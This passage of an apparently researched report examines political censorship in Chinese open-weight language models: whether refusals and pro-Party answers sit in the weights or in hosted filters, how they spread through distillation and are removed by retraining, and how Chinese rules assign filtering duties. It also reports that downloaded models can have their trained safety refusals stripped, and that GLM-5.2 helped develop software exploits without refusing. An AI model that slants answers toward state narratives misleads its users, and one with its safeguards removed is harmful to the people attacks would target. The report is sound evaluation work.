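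The reference models matter because some questions about China also ask for something dangerous. In January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and concluded that even the open-source model reflected Communist Party policy, The Washington Times (2025) reported. *R1dacted* examined a public set of the same size, probably the same one, and found that o3-mini-high censored about 83 percent of it, so a model's refusal to answer a question from that set is weak evidence of Chinese censorship.

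R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of the 10,030 questions. It gave the rest a standard answer favourable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China and that reunification would surely come. In both kinds of response, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

Because the researchers had selected these questions for being censored, they wrote a second set to measure how often R1 censors, with 30 questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 percent in 86. The Great Leap Forward category had the lowest rate, at two thirds.

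R1 was less strict in some other languages. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, it censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. It also summarised and translated the banned articles without any sign of censorship. A keyword filter would probably have caught the forbidden names in those articles, so this result suggests R1 had learned to recognise a kind of question.

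The paper says that R1's censorship is present in copies people run themselves, and that all its experiments used released weights. However, the researchers used a hosted copy of at least one model, DeepSeek-V3, which they reached through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Cloud companies can add their own filters, but Microsoft would have no reason to insert praise for the Chinese government, so the standard answers almost certainly came from the weights.

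DeepSeek-V3, which the company released a month before R1 and used in training it, censored only 13.4 percent of the same questions. The comparison exaggerates the difference because R1 was already known to censor these questions, but it still suggests that the two models differed considerably.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, the newer open-weight models mostly slanted their answers instead of refusing. People who try one of these models at home and get an answer to every question may wrongly conclude that the censorship is gone.

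### The claim that the model does all the censoring

The weights do not always contain all of a service's censorship, so a private copy can be less censored than the official chatbot. *R1dacted* found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused almost nothing as a download but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The paper gives no figures for the website, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Spörer found a similar gap when Moonshot's own API blocked requests that Kimi K2.6 answered through a proxy. That test only covered financial questions, so it can't show how the two routes would compare on political history.

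A third study, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), used only DeepSeek's API, so its results combine the effects of the weights with those of any filters on the company's servers. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed. Twelve requests produced no answer. Four were blocked externally with the error "Content Exists Risk". The other eight came back blank, probably for the same reason, although a server fault is also possible.

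Qiu and colleagues compared each of the remaining answers with the reasoning R1 wrote before it. In 72 cases, about 11 percent of the subjects, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the answer contained none. The researchers treat these cases as censorship. The measure is crude because an answer can discuss an event without repeating its name.

None of the 20 comparison subjects, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, produced an answer of this kind. But with so small a sample, that would happen about one time in ten even if ordinary subjects had the same 11 percent rate (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). The typical comparison answer kept more of the keywords from its reasoning than the typical answer on a sensitive subject, which is better evidence that answers on sensitive subjects left something out.

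Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and had it write an answer. R1's own answers contained fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation than V3's did. Part of that difference may reflect the two models' writing habits. Training is a likelier cause of the omissions than a filter, but only a test of the downloaded weights on the same subjects could determine which is responsible.

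The two studies of R1 differ on when it writes out its reasoning. In *R1dacted*, R1 skipped its reasoning when it censored a question, in both Chinese and English. In the other study, which used DeepSeek's API, it wrote reasoning every time it answered. The studies used different questions, and possibly a different template or settings, so R1's behaviour on one host may not predict its behaviour on another.

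### Models trained on a Chinese model's answers

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek published six models distilled from R1 with about 800,000 examples. *R1dacted* found that these models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 questions. These results suggest that little of R1's censorship transferred to the models DeepSeek released, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites the same research as evidence that it does transfer to distilled models.

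Censorship can transfer to another model if the training examples contain it. *R1dacted* describes a separate experiment in which an Alibaba model was trained on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested on 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten censored answers added, the model censored its responses to 82 percent of the questions, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. With ten identical refusals, the figure was 98.5 percent. The model also began to censor other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

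DeepSeek's 800,000 examples therefore probably included very few censored answers. The company has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether it deliberately removed political questions or just focused on mathematics and programming.

A test of a 2026 model had a similar result. DeepSeek V4 Flash denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a new model that the American company CTGT distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar one about something else, and had models from four American companies judge the answers.

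The study covered only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT designed the new model for financial work, and if most of the training examples were about finance, they contained little censorship to copy. The company also sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring customers about distillation.

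### Retrained versions of R1

Some companies have tried to remove the censorship by training R1 further. The American search company Perplexity published a version called R1-1776. *R1dacted* tested this version on its 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API and found no refusals and no standard pro-China answers. Microsoft also released a retrained R1, but the paper compares only Perplexity's version with the original.

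The researchers also got full answers from the original R1 to nearly 98 percent of the questions it had censored. R1 had evidently learned about these subjects before it was trained not to discuss them. The researchers compared 600 of these answers with those from Perplexity's R1-1776, using two OpenAI models to judge which were more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58 percent of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

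This result needs some caution because the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with the product of their own method, and the judges were language models, which can also make factual mistakes. But a model that never refuses can still be wrong, and further training may make it less accurate.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that other developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the "information guidance" in them. This is compatible with Perplexity's result, because the agency was concerned with whether answers leaned toward the official line, and the count of R1-1776's refusals and standard replies would miss a subtler slant. A developer who adapts a model for customer service also has less reason than Perplexity did to spend money changing its answers about Chinese politics.

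### Tests of newer open models

In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points on average, close to the figure for the May 2025 version of R1. The share was 7 percent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

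These scores are better evidence about the weights than a count of refusals would be, because a filter can't insert a talking point into an otherwise full answer. But CAISI's summaries of the two tests don't describe how it ran the models, and a hosted copy could have had a system prompt that influenced its answers.

CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* looked for official Chinese framing in answers about other countries' politics. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Across the ten most affected topics, the share of answers with significant Party framing rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. A company abroad that uses such a model for questions about Australian foreign policy, for example, could get slanted answers without mentioning a subject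 banned in China.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured explicit refusals in English and compared prompts about China with prompts about foreign subjects.

| Model | Refused, China (%) | Refused, foreign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 |

The gap is too large to put down to general caution, at least for the last three models. But these rates alone aren't enough to determine how many of the refusals would remain in downloaded copies of the models.

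CAISI's 2026 evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro don't answer that question because neither includes a score for political censorship. They could have, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) on servers it controlled, where no Chinese filter could interfere. For GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that the companies' own APIs might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

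In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, although the government's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish them "as appropriate".

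Claims about the trend are hard to check without newer scores. An article in Just Security argues that a locally hosted Chinese model still repeats Party talking points, and the tests support this. The article also claims that CAISI found each new model more closely aligned with those talking points, in Mandarin, English and other languages. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit this claim well. The model was about as censored in Chinese as a version of R1 half a year older, and CAISI described it as relatively uncensored in the other three languages.

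### Who replaces the missing layers in China

In China, the duty to filter falls on whoever offers the model to the public. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Measures therefore don't require a keyword filter for a student who runs DeepSeek's weights on a laptop or a factory that uses them only for its own staff.

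Publishing weights probably doesn't count as providing a service in this sense either. SAMR and SAC define a provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI services through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces or similar means, and a file on Hugging Face generates nothing until someone runs it. The phrase "or similar means" leaves some doubt, but most large developers have to comply anyway because they also run a chatbot or an API.

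If another company downloads the weights and opens a chatbot to the public, it becomes the provider, even though it did not train the model. It takes on all of a provider's duties, including maintaining its own input check, monitoring staff, complaints channel and keyword list, and the model must still pass the standard's tests.

Having the weights makes some of this easier, because the company can retrain the model to correct safety problems without the original developer's help. The training data requirements are harder to meet, because the standard expects a provider to have checked the data and recorded where it came from, and developers of open-weight models usually keep their data private. A company that builds on a model already on file may avoid this problem by using the lighter registration procedure, which doesn't require a safety assessment.

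The standard has separate rules for models that run on the user's own device, such as a phone. Under clause 6.7, the provider must do the following:

- It must have users activate the service through an official channel.
- It must install a security module that reviews what the model writes, with keyword libraries or similar technology.
- The module must keep safety logs that it can upload or that someone can export from the device.
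- When the device is online, the provider must regularly update the keywords and security settings.

The clause thus puts an external layer on hardware that the provider doesn't control. Keyword lists work well there because they are small, and a phone that can barely run one model has little room for another. Ten thousand keywords of four Chinese characters take up about 120 kilobytes, whereas the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion weights, needs about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

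An offline device keeps its old list of blocked keywords, so staff can't block a new subject on it overnight. This is less risky for the provider than it would be on a website, because the offline model can't search for news, though it could still summarise a report the user had saved.

Assessors check that the module and its update mechanism exist. They don't have to measure how much forbidden text the module misses, and "regularly" has no minimum interval. The clause is aimed at companies that sell or distribute a finished product containing a model. It is hard to apply to people who download weights for themselves, since they have no provider to activate the service or send them keywords.

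### Who replaces them abroad

A company that hosts a Chinese model only for users abroad doesn't have to meet these requirements. It can add its own filters, copy part of the Chinese design or add nothing. Just Security notes that an American host can also keep all data on American hardware, where no one in Beijing can change an API. The slants trained into the model remain unless someone retrains it.

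Users may not know which model they are talking to. The Psychological Defence Agency warns that, under the current EU AI Act, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model. The Chinese standard is slightly more demanding because it recommends that chatbot providers tell the public which foundation model they use, but assessors treat this as optional.

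DeepSeek's own filter screens for violence, self-harm and hacking as well as political content, so a host that runs only the weights loses those protections too. The host then has to rely on what the model learned in training or build replacements.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give an idea of how much training alone can do. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

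In these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' external safeguards on and added none to GLM-5.2, so it compared complete services with a bare model. The results fairly represent what users get from each, since people who host GLM-5.2 themselves start with no external safeguards, but they are a poor measure of which company trained its model more carefully.

A host that adds a good filter can narrow the gap for its own users, but it can't protect against people who download the weights and run them without the filter. CAISI notes that those people can also remove the refusals trained into the model. This risk becomes more serious as open models improve. On a test of developing software attacks, CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 percent, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier.

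Albergotti concludes from the CTGT study that if people can easily strip out censorship, they can strip out other safeguards too. The evidence on political censorship doesn't prove this, because CTGT didn't test prompts that might trigger general safety rules. But the two kinds of refusal come from similar training, and CAISI's warning suggests the same conclusion.

### Do developers train export models more lightly?

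External layers might allow Chinese developers to build less censorship into the weights they publish. The company's filters would keep its chatbot acceptable in China, while foreign users would download a model that answered more freely and was easier to sell. A developer could publish a less censored model than the one it uses in China, or it could train a single model to censor only lightly and rely on the filters for the rest.

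Chinese developers may censor their models less for foreign customers. The best evidence is that QwQ-32B's weights answered more freely than Alibaba's website. DeepSeek's distilled models also answered freely. Differences between languages fit this explanation too, since Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far fewer Party talking points in English than in Chinese, and foreign customers mostly use English.

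All of this has other explanations. A developer that tests its models mainly in Chinese will train them most thoroughly in Chinese, without considering exports. The Chinese text in the training data is also already more heavily censored. QwQ and the distilled models were specialised in reasoning, and their developers may have spent little effort on adding or removing political censorship. The refusal count for QwQ also leaves out slanted answers, which were the main form of censorship in R1.

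The rules count against the second version of the hypothesis. The model behind a Chinese chatbot must reach the 90 percent qualified rate without filters, on test questions in every language the service supports. That leaves some room for forbidden answers, but a company that wanted to release much milder weights abroad would need to train a separate model for China, which costs money and complicates updates.

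R1 is the clearest case against the hypothesis. DeepSeek had filters around its chatbot in early 2025 and still published weights that censored nearly every sensitive question in English. V4 Flash, its 2026 model, also refused or whitewashed political subjects in CTGT's test. DeepSeek therefore either had no policy of lighter censorship for export or applied it badly.

On present evidence, uneven training explains the results better than a deliberate export strategy does. Comparing the weights a company publishes with the model behind its Chinese chatbot would provide better evidence. Officials could do this with the unmoderated test accounts that companies supply when they file. Outsiders could compare full answers from both, with web search switched off. If the chatbot's answers followed the official line much more closely, the company might have made a separate export version, although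 a system prompt could have the same effect. Internal company training instructions or data that differed between the two versions would be stronger evidence.

Repeated measurements could test the idea that one model censors less because the company's filters censor more. If so, each new set of published weights should be less slanted as the filters improve, while the company's chatbot stays as strict as before. Researchers would have to put the same questions to every version. Even CAISI's two sets of scores from 2025 can't be compared this way, because CAISI expanded its list of questions between September and November.
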